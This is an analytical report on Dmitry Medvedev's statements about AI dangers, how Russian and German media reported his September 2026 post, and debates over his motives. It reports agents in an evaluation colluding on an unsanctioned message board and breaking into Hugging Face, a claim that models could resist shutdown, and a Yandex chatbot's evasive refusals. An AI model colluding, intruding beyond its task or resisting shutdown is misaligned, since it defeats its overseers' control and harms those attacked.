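# How analysts and media have read Dmitry Medvedev's AI warnings

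## What has Medvedev said about the dangers of AI?

Dmitry Medvedev, a former president of Russia and now deputy chairman of its Security Council, has spoken about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2021. He has warned of biological weapons made with AI, mass unemployment, weapons that choose whom to kill and software that wrecks a nuclear power plant. His most prominent statement is a short post of 14 September 2026, "On AI and the end of the world", which ends with the hope that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more able than people in nearly every field, might take pity on its makers. Over the same years he has urged Russia to keep up in the race to build AI and has confirmed that its military uses the technology. Abroad he is better known for threatening nuclear war, which makes his motives harder to judge. He may believe what he says about AI, or he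 may be shaping public opinion in the Russian state's favour or sending a message to other governments or his own leadership.

### Medvedev's offices

Medvedev was president from 2008 to 2012 and prime minister from 2012 to 2020. Life.ru's *Медведев объяснил, чего действительно стоит бояться в эпоху ИИ* (2026) lists his current posts as deputy chairman of the Security Council and first deputy chairman of the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinates arms production. He also chairs United Russia, the ruling party, and the board of trustees of the Skolkovo Foundation, which runs a technology hub outside Moscow.

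None of these positions lets Medvedev set AI policy alone. The president chairs the Security Council, which advises on national security and coordinates policy. As its deputy chairman, Medvedev can bring officials together and ask them for proposals, as he has done on AI, but the president and the government make the decisions. He also has some influence over legislation through United Russia and contact with Russian AI companies through Skolkovo. His warnings are therefore the views of a senior official with access to decision-makers, and Russia's policy may differ from them.

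### Statements from June 2021 to August 2026

The earliest and most practical of these statements came on 8 June 2021, when Medvedev addressed a meeting on protecting Russia's national interests in AI development. He asked for recommendations on the ethics of AI and for an official position on what he called sensitive issues. According to TASS's *Medvedev calls to think about possibly banning certain forms of AI*, these were a possible ban on certain forms of AI, limits on its use in certain spheres, and "external control" over its development. He did not say which forms of AI he meant. He also told the officials not to overdo it, since Russia might ban something "very important for human development" and be left out.

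At the same meeting he said Russia should take a much larger part in international talks on AI. TASS quoted him naming UNESCO, the G20, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the Council of Europe, "at least while we are still there" (Russia's membership of the last ended in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine). He had most hope for BRICS, which then consisted of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. He suggested its members could draft a document on cooperation that might eventually refer to model laws in areas such as driverless transport and AI in healthcare. He said European countries were working energetically on such rules and had not invited Russia. One benefit of taking part, he said, would be to help shape Russia's "image as an active participant" in the debate.

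In December 2024, after a meeting of one of the Security Council's inter-agency commissions, Medvedev wrote on the Russian social network VKontakte that biotechnology promised economic and social gains but also brought the danger of bioterrorism and new biological weapons created with AI. According to TASS's *Medvedev sounds alarm on AI's potential in biological weapons creation*, he singled out the convergence of AI with synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, which could speed up the development of life-saving drugs but also raise biological risks. He said nobody could tell who would use such weapons or how. He proposed a reliable Russian defence against bioterrorism and did not mention the international talks he had favoured in 2021.

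The next two statements are mainly about Russian capability. On 30 September 2025, speaking also as head of Skolkovo's trustees, Medvedev listed the fields in which Russia was already using AI. TASS's *Russia is actively using AI in military technologies* quoted him as including "security in the broadest sense and military technologies" alongside medicine and weather. He said Skolkovo had about 300 AI companies and that he expected good results from having so many in one place. He also insisted that AI must remain under human control, but did not explain what that would require of a military system.

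On 2 February 2026, Medvedev gave an interview to TASS, Reuters and Wargonzo, a pro-war Russian military blogging project. He said new technologies, above all AI, would drive "the fate of humanity", and that trouble was to be expected where people took no personal part in decisions. Russia was nonetheless in the race with everyone else, he said, and the most important thing was to "not lag too far behind". Comparing AI with nuclear weapons, he said fewer countries had more or less modern generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) than belonged to the nuclear club, according to TASS's *Medvedev highlights Russia's push to compete in AI 'race,' create generative AI*. He named the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and several European states as making progress. He said Russia was working on it and he hoped it would succeed.

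His broadest treatment of the dangers came the following month, in an article for the Russian magazine Expert. According to the summary in TASS's *Breakthrough innovations, new threats to humanity*, the article covers, alongside AI, attacks on satellites, criminal uses of drones, Western "Russophobia" and an alleged American network of some 400 military biological laboratories, a long-standing Russian accusation that Washington denies. His general argument is that technology has moved faster than humanity was prepared for. Medvedev writes that progress means striking deals with the power that "eternally wills evil and eternally works good", which is how the devil introduces himself in Goethe's *Faust*.

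On AI itself the article makes several separate claims:

- Automation threatens millions of jobs and could bring exponential growth in unemployment. Even "elite professions" such as traders and financial analysts are at risk.
- Giving AI control of large production facilities that use critical technologies carries global risks, much greater than the threat from hackers.
- Drones distance the killer from the victim and so lower the threshold for using force. Autonomous combat systems go further, because algorithms without mercy or compassion would then decide on life and death. He calls this an "eschatological paradox".
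- A superintelligence would not have to obey the Three Laws of Robotics, the rules that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented to stop robots from harming people, since "it will owe its origin not to humans, but to itself".

The last of these is the closest he comes in the article to an argument about loss of control, where AI systems act against human instructions and people cannot stop or correct them. He seems to picture an AI that has improved itself so far that its makers' rules no longer apply to it, but he does not explain why self-improvement would have that effect.

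Seven weeks later he sounded relaxed. On 1 May 2026, he told staff at the Almazov medical research centre in St Petersburg that a doctor and an AI can both get a diagnosis wrong, but that humans have the final say. For the rest, he said, one could ask Elon Musk, who was much more downbeat, "but we don't share his pessimism". According to TASS's *Prominent politician says Musk's pessimism regarding AI not shared in Russia*, Musk had just told a court, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that AI could pose an existential threat like the one in the film *The Terminator*. Medvedev was reassuring doctors about a diagnostic tool, so the line about Musk reads as an aside.

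Medvedev's tone had changed again by 28 August 2026, when he met participants in the Festival of New Media. He said everyone but the lazy was writing that AI was about to slip out of control, and that there were examples of this. He said AI was already joining up with its "possible partners" and creating bots to break into companies' security systems, although nobody had given it that task. He added that one could sketch an apocalyptic scenario from there. RIA Novosti's *Медведев предупредил о рисках утраты контроля над ИИ* (2026) also reports his prediction that AI would bring surprises in the coming years, some positive and some negative.

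The RIA Novosti report does not name the incident Medvedev had in mind. His description resembles one from the month before, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR found in August that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Medvedev probably meant this episode, judging by the match in timing and detail.

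Asked about military AI at the same meeting, he answered, "Do we use it? Yes, we do," according to Kondratyeva's *Медведев* (2026), published by the state broadcaster's news site Vesti. He added that the largest Western AI companies follow their governments' line, are hostile to Russia, intentionally or not, and supply its enemy with information about targets. He called for Russia to develop its own technology in response, but without shutting itself off behind an "iron curtain", as Life.ru's *Медведев призвал развивать российские технологии без «железного занавеса»* (2026) put it.

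### The post of 14 September 2026

Medvedev published "On AI and the end of the world" on his 61st birthday, on Telegram and on MAX, a Russian messaging service. Lenta.ru's *Опасность ИИ* (2026) cites the Telegram post under the title «Про ИИ и конец света». The post is brief and sarcastic, but it contains an argument.

Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Медведев оценил угрозу гибели человечества от ИИ* (2026) opens with Medvedev addressing the growing worry about uncontrolled AI. He says clever people such as Musk have long voiced such fears and asks whether they are real. "The answer is simple: they are real," he replies.

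He then writes that the creators of generative AI are being disingenuous because they do not fear for "us" or for *Homo sapiens* as a whole. He calls the prospect of an AI grown insolent with its own power destroying humanity "quite foggy". The Russian word, *туманна*, means hazy or unclear. He plays down the danger without giving it a probability or calling extinction impossible.

Medvedev warns of an industrial accident rather than extinction. He says a program using advanced AI to run a large plant or a transport hub can certainly do colossal damage, perhaps by making aircraft collide in mid-air or destroying a nuclear power station. People would then, he says, come for the AI's creators with lawsuits worth billions, or simply spread their brains over the wall, with "human" added in brackets to distinguish them from artificial brains. In the version quoted by Kuznetsov (2026), in *Медведев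 рассказал о катастрофе, которую может спровоцировать ИИ*, he says this is what the developers are really afraid of. He gives no evidence of what any developer privately fears, so this claim is an accusation about motives, and the accident scenario does not depend on it.

Medvedev writes that the most obvious course would be for countries to agree on common principles for regulating AI, which would give everyone "at least some chance" of controlling its development. He then rules this out because of the greed of corporations and "the insatiability of human passions". The only option left, he writes, is to count on the mercy of the victor. AI has no evident emotions yet, and nobody knows what the "great superintelligence" will be like, but he suggests that perhaps it will pity its parents. *Медведев заявил, что миру нужно надеяться на милость ИИ* (Kuznetsov, 2026) reproduces this closing passage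 in full.

The end of Medvedev's post is hard to reconcile with the middle. A superintelligence that might or might not show its human parents mercy would already have defeated them, which is much closer to the extinction story he has just called foggy than to a failure in air traffic control. The closing lines may be a joke, but if he means them, he takes the remote danger more seriously than the middle of the post suggests. His argument about regulation also has a gap. Governments have the power to make companies obey rules, and he does not explain why corporate greed would stop them from using it.

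### Recurring claims and contradictions

Several of Medvedev's warnings recur. The runaway plant he described in September repeats the Expert article's example of a critical facility, with an airport and a reactor added as specifics. He mentioned biological weapons in both December 2024 and March 2026. He also returned to superintelligence, saying in March that it owes people nothing and in September that it may pity them. His most consistent theme is human control, which he called for in 2021 and 2025 and treated as already established in medical practice in May 2026. However, he has grown more pessimistic about international rules. In 2021 he had a list of forums and a plan for a BRICS document, but five years later he considered agreement an obvious step that could not be achieved.

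Medvedev's remarks about Musk shifted between May, when he said he did not share Musk's pessimism, and September, when he called the fears real. He did not fully reverse his position, since he still declined to predict extinction in the September post. His August remark about hacking bots falls between the two positions. The summer's events may have alarmed him, but he has not said that they changed his mind.

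Medvedev's statements on military AI are harder to reconcile. In March he objected to machines that decide on life and death, and in August he confirmed, with no sign of unease, that Russia uses AI for military purposes. The two positions are compatible if a person makes every decision to kill, as his demand for human control presumably implies. But he has not said which systems Russia uses or how much they do without human approval, so it is impossible to tell from his statements alone whether Russian practice meets his own standard.

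The widest tension in Medvedev's statements is between alarm about AI and support for the race to build it. It dates to the 2021 meeting, where he raised the idea of a ban and the fear of being left out almost together. A person can consistently think a technology dangerous and still not want rivals to have it alone. Governments have long reasoned this way about nuclear weapons, and Medvedev made the nuclear comparison himself. But competition between states is then an obstacle to any agreement, and Russia is one of the competitors. In his September post, Medvedev blames corporations and human passions in general, and leaves out the race he described in February.

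He has since put more of the blame on the West. On 16 November 2026, Vedomosti's *Медведев назвал ИИ инструментом доминирования над Глобальным Югом и Востоком* (2026) reported that he had called AI a new tool with which "neocolonialists" dominate the peoples of the Global South and East. This is closer to his August complaint about hostile Western companies than to his September post. If the danger is that other countries control AI, Russia has a reason to build more of its own, whereas colliding aircraft and a merciless superintelligence would give every country, including Russia, a reason to hold back.

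## How did Russian and Western media report the warnings?

Russian outlets reported Medvedev's post of 14 September 2026 within hours. Eleven of them ran at least fourteen stories that day, most of which repeated parts of the post without comment. They chose different parts, so some readers saw his warning that AI could cause a catastrophe and others saw his claim that the end of the world was still far off. Outlets outside Russia covered the post much less, and general English-language searches find only one report, on a German news site.

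### Who owns the Russian outlets

Most of the eleven outlets belong to the Russian state or receive state funding. RIA Novosti names Rossiya Segodnya, a federal state enterprise, as its founder. The state also funds RT, which is best known for its foreign-language channels but covered the post on its Russian site. Vesti belongs to the state broadcaster VGTRK, and the Russian parliament publishes Parlamentskaya Gazeta. The tabloid site Life.ru declares financial support from the digital development ministry. The Moscow city government runs the news channel Moskva 24 and bought the mass-market weekly Argumenty i Fakty in 2014. Lenta.ru is part of the internet group Rambler, which the state-controlled bank Sber took over in 2020.

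Vedomosti, a business daily, is privately owned, but several of its senior editors resigned in 2020 over a new editor-in-chief whom they accused of censorship. The remaining two outlets are Govorit Moskva, a talk-radio station, and Infox, a smaller news site.

### One post, fourteen headlines

The headlines, translated here, fall into four groups according to which part of the post the editors put first. Where an outlet ran two stories, Moscow times are included to distinguish them.

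| Subject of the headline | Outlet | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction is unclear or remote | Argumenty i Fakty | "Medvedev calls prospect of humanity's death from AI foggy" |
| | Govorit Moskva | The same, with his first name added |
| | Infox | "Prospect of humanity's death from AI is foggy" |
| | RT, 11:54 | "Medvedev calls prospect of end of the world from AI foggy" |
| | Life.ru, 08:47 | "Spoiler: the end of the world is still far off" (second half) |
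| The danger | Vedomosti | "Medvedev calls AI risks real and warns of possible catastrophes" |
| | Vesti, 08:39 | "Medvedev describes a catastrophe that AI could provoke" |
| | Lenta.ru | "Medvedev speaks out about the end of the world" |
| | Parlamentskaya Gazeta | "Medvedev assesses the threat of humanity's death from AI" |
| Regulation | RIA Novosti | "Countries will not agree common principles of AI regulation because of greed" |
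| | RT, 08:15 | "Countries will be unable to agree on AI control because of corporate greed" |
| | Moskva 24 | "Countries ought to agree on common principles for regulating AI" |
| | Life.ru, 09:00 | "Countries want to tame AI, but corporations are already pulling it their way" (second half) |
| AI's mercy | Vesti, 08:56 | "Medvedev says the world must hope for AI's mercy" |

Most of these headlines have a basis in the post, which calls the fears real and, a few lines later, calls the prospect of extinction foggy. An editor could make the post alarming or reassuring by choosing where to stop quoting. Govorit Moskva did a little of both. Its headline described extinction as a foggy prospect, and directly below was a warning that AI could well do damage.

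Life.ru reinterpreted Medvedev's remarks as well as selecting from them. It told readers that the end of the world was "still far off" and that AI was unlikely to destroy humanity, although a foggy danger can still be a near one. It also credited him with saying that such systems are especially dangerous when nobody can step in quickly to prevent a wrong decision. That point is absent from the long extracts that Vesti printed and looks like Life.ru's own addition. The story also got the date and Medvedev's age wrong, giving them as 14 September 2025 and 60, apparently because someone had reused the previous year's birthday note.

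Lenta.ru exaggerated in the other direction. It paraphrased Medvedev as saying that AI could do colossal damage "to the planet", when he had written about a program that runs a large plant or a transport hub. Its title for search engines also presented the story as the opinion of "the Russian authorities", which overstated the standing of a post on Medvedev's own channel. Its reference to the end of the world, however, came from Medvedev's title for the post, and its opening sentence reported that he found extinction a foggy prospect.

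The stories about regulation left out most of the danger Medvedev described. RIA Novosti quoted only the three sentences in which he says that countries should try to agree on principles and will fail. In them Medvedev blames human passions as well as corporate greed, but RIA's opening line and the summary above it, written by RIA's own AI tool, mention only the corporations. Life.ru's second story presented the passage as a conflict between governments that want to restrain AI and companies that stand in their way, though Medvedev had not written that any government wanted an agreement.

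RT's two stories omitted parts of Medvedev's post, which made it seem milder and the danger more remote. The 08:15 story dealt with greed and regulation. The 11:54 story reported that extinction was a foggy prospect and that people could count only on the AI's humanity. Neither mentioned colliding aircraft, a destroyed nuclear power station or any other accident, although accidents were the one outcome Medvedev said could certainly happen. RT also shortened a quotation with an ellipsis, and the missing words include his charge that AI's creators are disingenuous.

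Newsroom routine probably explains the variety in these choices better than any agreed political line. State-owned outlets published alarming and reassuring versions on the same morning, which does not fit a political instruction. At Vesti, one journalist, Sergei Kuznetsov, wrote both the story about a catastrophe and, 17 minutes later, the story about hoping for mercy. RT and Life.ru also published two stories each, though the post was only a few paragraphs long. Newsrooms that depend on traffic have a reason to get several stories out of one post. A reader could have put together most of Medvedev's argument from Kuznetsov's two stories and Parlamentskaya Gazeta, which covered the opening.

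### What the reports added to the post

Outlets added a line or two of context at the end of their stories, usually with a link to their earlier coverage. RT recalled that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had called for strict regulation of AI, and that Geoffrey Hinton, often called one of AI's "godfathers", had warned that losing control of it could lead to human extinction. Parlamentskaya Gazeta mentioned a warning by 25 leading mathematicians about the harm AI might do to mathematics. Lenta.ru noted that the developer of ChatGPT had expressed doubts about the safety of AI.

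Vesti paired Medvedev's post with a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, that a sufficiently advanced model could resist commands to shut down. The post accused AI's creators of worrying about lawsuits rather than about humanity, but Amodei is one of those creators and was describing a loss of control. Medvedev could answer that Amodei was being disingenuous too. Vesti did not point out the tension, and its readers may well have taken the remark as support for Medvedev.

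Neither these stories nor those by RIA Novosti and Govorit Moskva quoted anyone responding to the post. They included no engineer's assessment of whether an AI program could in practice fly aircraft into each other or wreck a reactor, and no company's reply to the accusation about its motives. The reporters did not mention that in 2021 Medvedev had proposed the kind of international work he now called hopeless. They also did not mention that elections to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, were due at the end of that week. Medvedev chairs the ruling party, a post RIA had given in its August report on AI but omitted in September.

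State ownership may partly explain the lack of objections, since an employee of a state agency has little to gain by arguing with the deputy chairman of the Security Council. But short news items are meant to relay a statement quickly, and many agencies elsewhere would have handled a politician's post in much the same way. RT's first story wrongly called Medvedev the Security Council's secretary, which looks more like haste than deference.

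### Coverage outside Russia

Anika Bube's *Dmitri Medwedew* (2026), published on the German news site news.de on the morning of 15 September, put a plane crash and destroyed nuclear power stations in the headline and described the "ex-Kremlin chief" as warning of catastrophe. The introduction describes a future in which AI could threaten all of humanity. The headline, the introduction and the three summary points above it do not mention that Medvedev considered extinction a foggy prospect. To a German who read that far, Medvedev would have seemed much more frightened than he did to a Russian who had glanced at Argumenty i Fakty.

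Unlike the Russian reporters, Bube offered a judgement of the post, calling its ending "remarkably fatalistic". That fairly describes the literal meaning, but the tone is harder to convey in German. Medvedev introduces the hope that AI will pity its parents with *авось*, a colloquial word for trusting to luck, which Russians often use with some irony about their own habit of doing so. The line can be read as a shrug or a joke as easily as an expression of despair.

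General searches found only one report, but they can miss agency items, paywalled stories and articles in other languages. They do not settle whether the post was covered by Reuters or by Meduza and The Moscow Times, two independent outlets that work from exile.

A lack of coverage would also not show that Western editors had dismissed Medvedev as a source on AI. Reuters had interviewed him in February, and AI was among the subjects. The post was short, in Russian, and announced no decision. It also competed with war news, such as RT's report that morning that Russia had shot down 399 Ukrainian drones overnight. Any of these things could matter more to an editor than Medvedev's credibility, and no editor has publicly given a reason.

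### How state agencies presented his other statements

The text the outlets reported on in September was only about AI. Medvedev's March 2026 article on technology, published in the magazine Expert, covered more subjects. The state news agency TASS published an English-language digest of it, with quotations grouped under seven headings. The first was "Western Russophobia", which included a passage on the "Ukrainian madness" that Medvedev says has gripped the West. The next five covered technological progress, threats in space, American biological laboratories, the ethics of war and the spread of drones. "AI threats" came last and did not include his objection to machines that decide whom to kill, which TASS had placed under the ethics of war.

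Foreign readers therefore came to an attack on the West and a disputed accusation against the Pentagon before they reached unemployment and superintelligence. This order makes the AI warnings easy to dismiss as another grievance, though Medvedev had covered all of these subjects in one article and the order may be his. TASS printed the claim that the laboratories had made "millions of people" hostages to deadly threats, and included no American reply. Its headline, however, was about breakthrough innovations and new threats to humanity and did not mention Russophobia.

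RIA Novosti split Medvedev's remarks at the Festival of New Media on 28 August into separate stories. At 18:56 it published one on the hostility of Western AI companies towards Russia, and at 19:40 one on AI already creating bots to break into companies' systems. RIA linked the earlier story beneath the later one, so readers would see the complaint about the West right after the warning about AI escaping human control. RIA's AI tool again wrote a summary. The summary attributed to Medvedev the claim that AI had begun joining up with "possible partners", but the next line stated as fact that AI was creating hacking bots.

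By November, Medvedev's complaint about the West had become the main story. Argumenty i Fakty reported on 16 November that he had explained why "neocolonialists" want AI to spread and that, in his view, the owners and top managers of the transnational corporations controlling digital infrastructure gained most from it. The paper had filed his September post under society, but it put this story in the opinion section of its politics pages. Vedomosti filed both stories under technology.

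## Are the warnings sincere concern, propaganda or signalling?

No analyst appears to have published a study of Medvedev's AI warnings. The specialists who have examined his motives were writing about his nuclear threats, the war in Ukraine or his quarrel with a Russian chatbot. Where their arguments are applied to the AI warnings below, that is an inference from his record, not the specialists' own judgement.

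### A reputation for threats

As president, Medvedev sought friendly relations with Europe and the United States, and many people abroad took him for a liberal. The Moscow Times' *Who Is Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's Hawkish Ex-President?* (2025) describes him as one of the Kremlin's most prominent anti-Western hawks. Most of that change became visible after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

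In March 2023, after the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin, Medvedev threatened to bomb any country that tried to enforce it. Around the same time, according to Mark Galeotti's *Dmitry Medvedev and the weakness of Putin’s Kremlin*, he read arms-industry officials a 1941 telegram in which Stalin promised to smash "as criminals" anyone who missed production targets.

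On 17 May 2024 Medvedev wrote on Telegram that Russia needed a "sanitary zone" wide enough to put its cities out of range of Ukraine's Western-supplied weapons. He said the zone would have to cover all of central Ukraine and much of the west, and extend to the Polish border or into Poland if Ukrainian strikes continued. Harward, Bailey and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, judged in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 18, 2024* that he was addressing Russians, because he had used his Russian-language channel, and that he may have wanted to raise enthusiasm before a costly summer offensive.

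His best-known clash came in the summer of 2025, when Donald Trump gave Russia a deadline to make peace. Medvedev called the ultimatum a "step towards war", as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump deploys two nuclear submarines* (2025) reported. On 31 July he reminded Trump of "Dead Hand", a partly automated Soviet system for launching nuclear missiles after an enemy strike has killed the country's leaders. The next day Trump ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", in case the "foolish and inflammatory statements" were more than words, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 1, 2025* (2025). Three days later Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia did not want to be drawn into such an exchange, as Meduza's *Kremlin spokesman says ‘everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric’* (2025) reported.

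Medvedev seems to enjoy the role. Meduza's *Dima shares his memes with the kids* (2025) recounts an April 2025 lecture in which he showed a mostly young audience slides of insults he had used on Telegram. Anyone who knows him from these episodes will reasonably discount his alarming language. But his AI post of September 2026 fits oddly with them. It has the same sarcasm and a taste for gore, yet he threatens no country in it and describes the worst outcome as unclear.

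### Does Medvedev speak for the Kremlin?

John Foreman, a former British defence attaché in Moscow, thinks people should stop listening to Medvedev. In *Medvedev Doesn’t Matter. Stop Acting Like He Does*, a Moscow Times opinion piece published after the submarine episode, Foreman (2025) calls the posts cynical and "born of self-interest and self-preservation". Medvedev owed his career to Putin, lost his allies while prime minister and then used the war to win back favour. Foreman suggests several overlapping motives: Medvedev works out Putin's priorities and goes one step further, hopes that conspicuous loyalty will protect his wealth, and may be waiting for a comeback after Putin. Foreman expects no comeback, because Medvedev has no power base and the other hawks despise him.

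Others had reached a similar view earlier. The New Statesman (2022) compared Medvedev with two hawks who had supplied fighters for the war, the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov and the mercenary chief Yevgeny Prigozhin, and described him as being in "near-irrelevance" beside them. The title of Meduza's profile, *Everything he does is meant to avoid suspicion* (2023), also suggests self-protection.

ISW partly disagrees. It accepts that Medvedev does not drive foreign policy, but in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 4, 2025* (2025) it judges that his statements are very likely part of an information effort directed from the top. Peskov had said that officials hold differing opinions and that only Putin's position counts. ISW regards this as a way of hiding Medvedev's usefulness, and points out that Putin and his inner circle have made similar nuclear threats. The Bulgarian news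 site Fakti also reports ISW's argument that Putin could censor Medvedev if he chose, since the Kremlin coordinates official statements and controls the Russian media.

That last argument is weaker than it seems, because Putin's tolerance of a post shows only that he does not much mind it, not that anyone ordered it. Foreman mentions that Medvedev went through "a period of enforced silence" after the clash with Trump, which could support either side. If someone made him stop, the Kremlin can control him, as ISW maintains. But if he had been following instructions, the Kremlin would hardly have needed to silence him unless those instructions had backfired.

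Galeotti's account falls between the two. In the notes to "What do you do with a problem like Medvedev?", an episode of his podcast *In Moscow's Shadows*, he connects Medvedev's decline with "chameleonic politics" and with the regime's need for scarecrows, presumably meaning figures alarming enough to make Putin look moderate. Medvedev could serve that purpose while choosing his own subjects.

The disagreement affects how foreign governments should read the AI warnings. If Foreman is right, the warnings express Medvedev's own opinions, or his guess at what Putin likes to hear. They would then be no guide to Russian policy, and a foreign government should treat them as neither an offer nor a threat. On ISW's view, they could matter even though Medvedev decides nothing, because someone above him would want an audience to accept a particular idea. It is hard to identify that idea. ISW reads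 his nuclear threats as attempts to frighten Western politicians out of helping Ukraine, but it is much less clear what a Western politician would do differently after reading that an AI might crash two aircraft.

### The Yandex dispute of May 2024

Analysts have commented directly on one of Medvedev's interventions about AI. On 19 May 2024 he attacked Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, whose voice assistant Alisa (Alice in English) had declined to answer questions about Ukraine. He was complaining about the chatbot's political answers, not warning about AI safety, and if anything he found it too cautious.

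The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot* gives the fullest account. Medvedev asked the chatbot when the United States passed its law allowing the seizure of Russian assets, and where there was a monument to Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whom Moscow invokes when it calls Ukraine's government fascist. The chatbot answered that it was still learning and did not want to look stupid. Medvedev then asked for the distance from Kyiv to Belgorod, a Russian city that Ukraine often shells. The chatbot gave 429 kilometres the first time but avoided the question when he repeated it, although he complained that it measured all other distances well.

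Medvedev called Yandex's chatbot "a terrible coward" and suggested that the company feared offending Western clients. He wrote that the service was "very incomplete" and that there were grounds to regard the company's current managers as foreign agents. That label, which Russia applies to critics of the state, bars them from standing for election or publishing advertising, among other restrictions.

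The Bell focused mostly on the timing. A few days earlier, Yandex's co-founder Arkady Volozh, who had lived in Israel since 2015, and his management team had handed the company to a consortium of Russian investors. The Bell concluded that Medvedev was targeting the managers and investors who had stayed in Russia after the invasion, and that staying might no longer be enough to protect them.

In *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 19, 2024*, Wolkov, Harward and colleagues (2024) interpreted Medvedev's threat against Yandex as a matter of information control. They wrote that he made it because the answers from Yandex's model did not match current Russian propaganda, and noted an RBK report that officials had already complained that other chatbots were not patriotic enough. They expected the Kremlin to keep struggling with the known shortcomings of language models.

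Nine months later, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty published *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025). The article opens with the quarrel and treats it as a sign of the ideological limits that hold Russian AI back, along with Western chip sanctions and the departure of about 100,000 IT specialists in 2022. Dobrynin argues that tightly censoring a model takes computing power, which China can spare more easily than Russia can.

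These three readings are compatible, and a remark by Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's head of AI development, supports all of them. He told a forum later that month that dodging questions was the best the company could do, because bad answers would probably have led to an outright ban. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* reports the exchange. Yandex had made its chatbot evasive to keep officials happy, but the evasiveness angered them. At the same forum Valery Fadeyev, head of the presidential human rights council, complained that ChatGPT at least presented both sides, while Igor Ashmanov, a fellow council member, wanted children to get a single answer.

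The evasions later became less common. Meduza's *A useless add-on* (2025) found that Yandex's model had stopped asking users to change the subject after it gained access to approved text from Ruwiki, a censored Russian alternative to Wikipedia. Its answers were still vague. A later audit of six AI models, described in The Kyiv Independent, found that Alice mostly endorsed Kremlin claims about the war. Res Publica, a Lithuanian site, reports that YandexGPT refused 27 per cent of questions in Russian and far fewer in foreign languages, and calls the model's self-censorship a survival strategy. These reports don't show that Medvedev's post caused the changes.

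When Medvedev wanted Yandex to behave differently, he named the company, described the fault and mentioned a penalty. In his September post on AI and the end of the world, he named no company and asked nobody to do anything. He has far less influence over an American laboratory than over a Moscow firm, which may explain some of the difference.

### The case for sincere concern

The best evidence that Medvedev is sincere is how early his warnings began. He asked officials to consider banning some forms of AI in June 2021, eight months before the invasion of Ukraine and before he had a hawkish persona to maintain. Foreman reads the wartime posts as displays of loyalty that protect a vulnerable man, which does not explain a peacetime request about AI ethics. Medvedev returned to the subject in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and many specialists take seriously the dangers he chose, such as engineered pathogens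 and failures at large plants.

His restraint in September is also some evidence of sincerity. Someone who only wanted to frighten people would have little reason to call human extinction a foggy prospect and then dwell on lawsuits. He also distinguished between an accident, which could certainly happen, and a takeover, which might not, as someone who had thought about the subject might do.

However, Medvedev has done very little in public about the dangers of AI. His reported statements since 2021 include a call for defences against bioterrorism but no second request for recommendations on AI, even though he still holds the office that allowed him to make the first. He has also used automation as a threat. In July 2025 he threatened Trump with Dead Hand, and by the following March he was deploring algorithms that decide on life and death without mercy. The contradiction does not prove that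 he was lying, since people can act against their beliefs, but it does suggest that the belief is a low priority for him.

Medvedev's repetition of his AI warnings is also weak evidence that he believes them. He has repeated his threats of war for years, and Foreman would say that repeating either theharm he threatens or the harm he warns about doesn't show that he means it.

### The case for propaganda

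A statement can be propaganda even if it is true and the speaker believes it. ISW's *A Primer on Russian Cognitive Warfare* emphasises that Russian messaging works partly through selective and partial truths, meant to get opponents to accept Russian premises and reason from them to conclusions that favour Moscow. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Lefebvre described this method in 1967 as "reflexive control". An analyst taking this approach would ask whom a warning blames and what its audience would conclude from it.

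Medvedev blamed hostile Western companies in August, greedy corporations in September and "neocolonialists" in November. TASS also presented his March warnings alongside complaints about the West. A reader who accepted all this would conclude that AI is dangerous chiefly because of who owns it, and that Russia needs its own. That conclusion would suit the Russian government, which, according to the same ISW primer, wants a world order with less American influence.

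The September post itself does not fit the argument well, because it is hard to see what the Russian state gains from it. Medvedev names no Western company or country, and his complaint about corporations applies to Yandex and Sber as much as to OpenAI. He also blames human passions, which are not specific to any country. His example of a catastrophe includes a destroyed nuclear power station, an awkward image for a country that sells reactors abroad. He also tells Russians that the fears about AI are real, while Putin, whom Dobrynin quotes, wants AI to penetrate "all spheres of our lives without exception".

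The mixed headlines in state media do not suggest a coordinated campaign either. ISW's framework is also too broad. If partial truths count as propaganda and individuals count as channels for it, almost any statement by a Russian official qualifies, and the label does not help distinguish one statement from another. Still, the November remarks fit the framework much better than the September ones, because their whole point is to accuse the West.

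### The case for signalling

Medvedev could be sending a message to other governments. He favours international rules but declares them impossible, which makes Russia look reasonable without making it responsible for the lack of rules.

The AI post was a poor signal to foreigners, though. Medvedev's nuclear threats in 2025 were addressed to someone and concerned a particular demand, and Trump answered within a day. The AI post had no addressee or particular demand, and no government is known to have replied. Medvedev knows how to propose talks, having named half a dozen forums for them in 2021, but the post proposed none. He also didn't say that Russia would refuse to negotiate if someone else proposed talks.

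He also published it in Russian, which suggests a domestic audience by the reasoning Harward and colleagues applied to his sanitary-zone post. That inference is uncertain, because he also posted the Dead Hand threat in Russian on Telegram and it reached the White House at once. Still, the intended recipient may have been in Moscow.

In *Why Is the Russian Elite So Keen to Cozy Up to Trump?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment's Russia centre, Pertsev (2025) argued that when members of the elite float proposals to Trump, their main audience is Putin, who still wants a landmark agreement with Washington. Medvedev's remarks on AI could likewise be meant for Putin, even though they appear to address the world. This would fit Foreman's description of Medvedev as someone who looks for Putin's priorities and then overshoots them.

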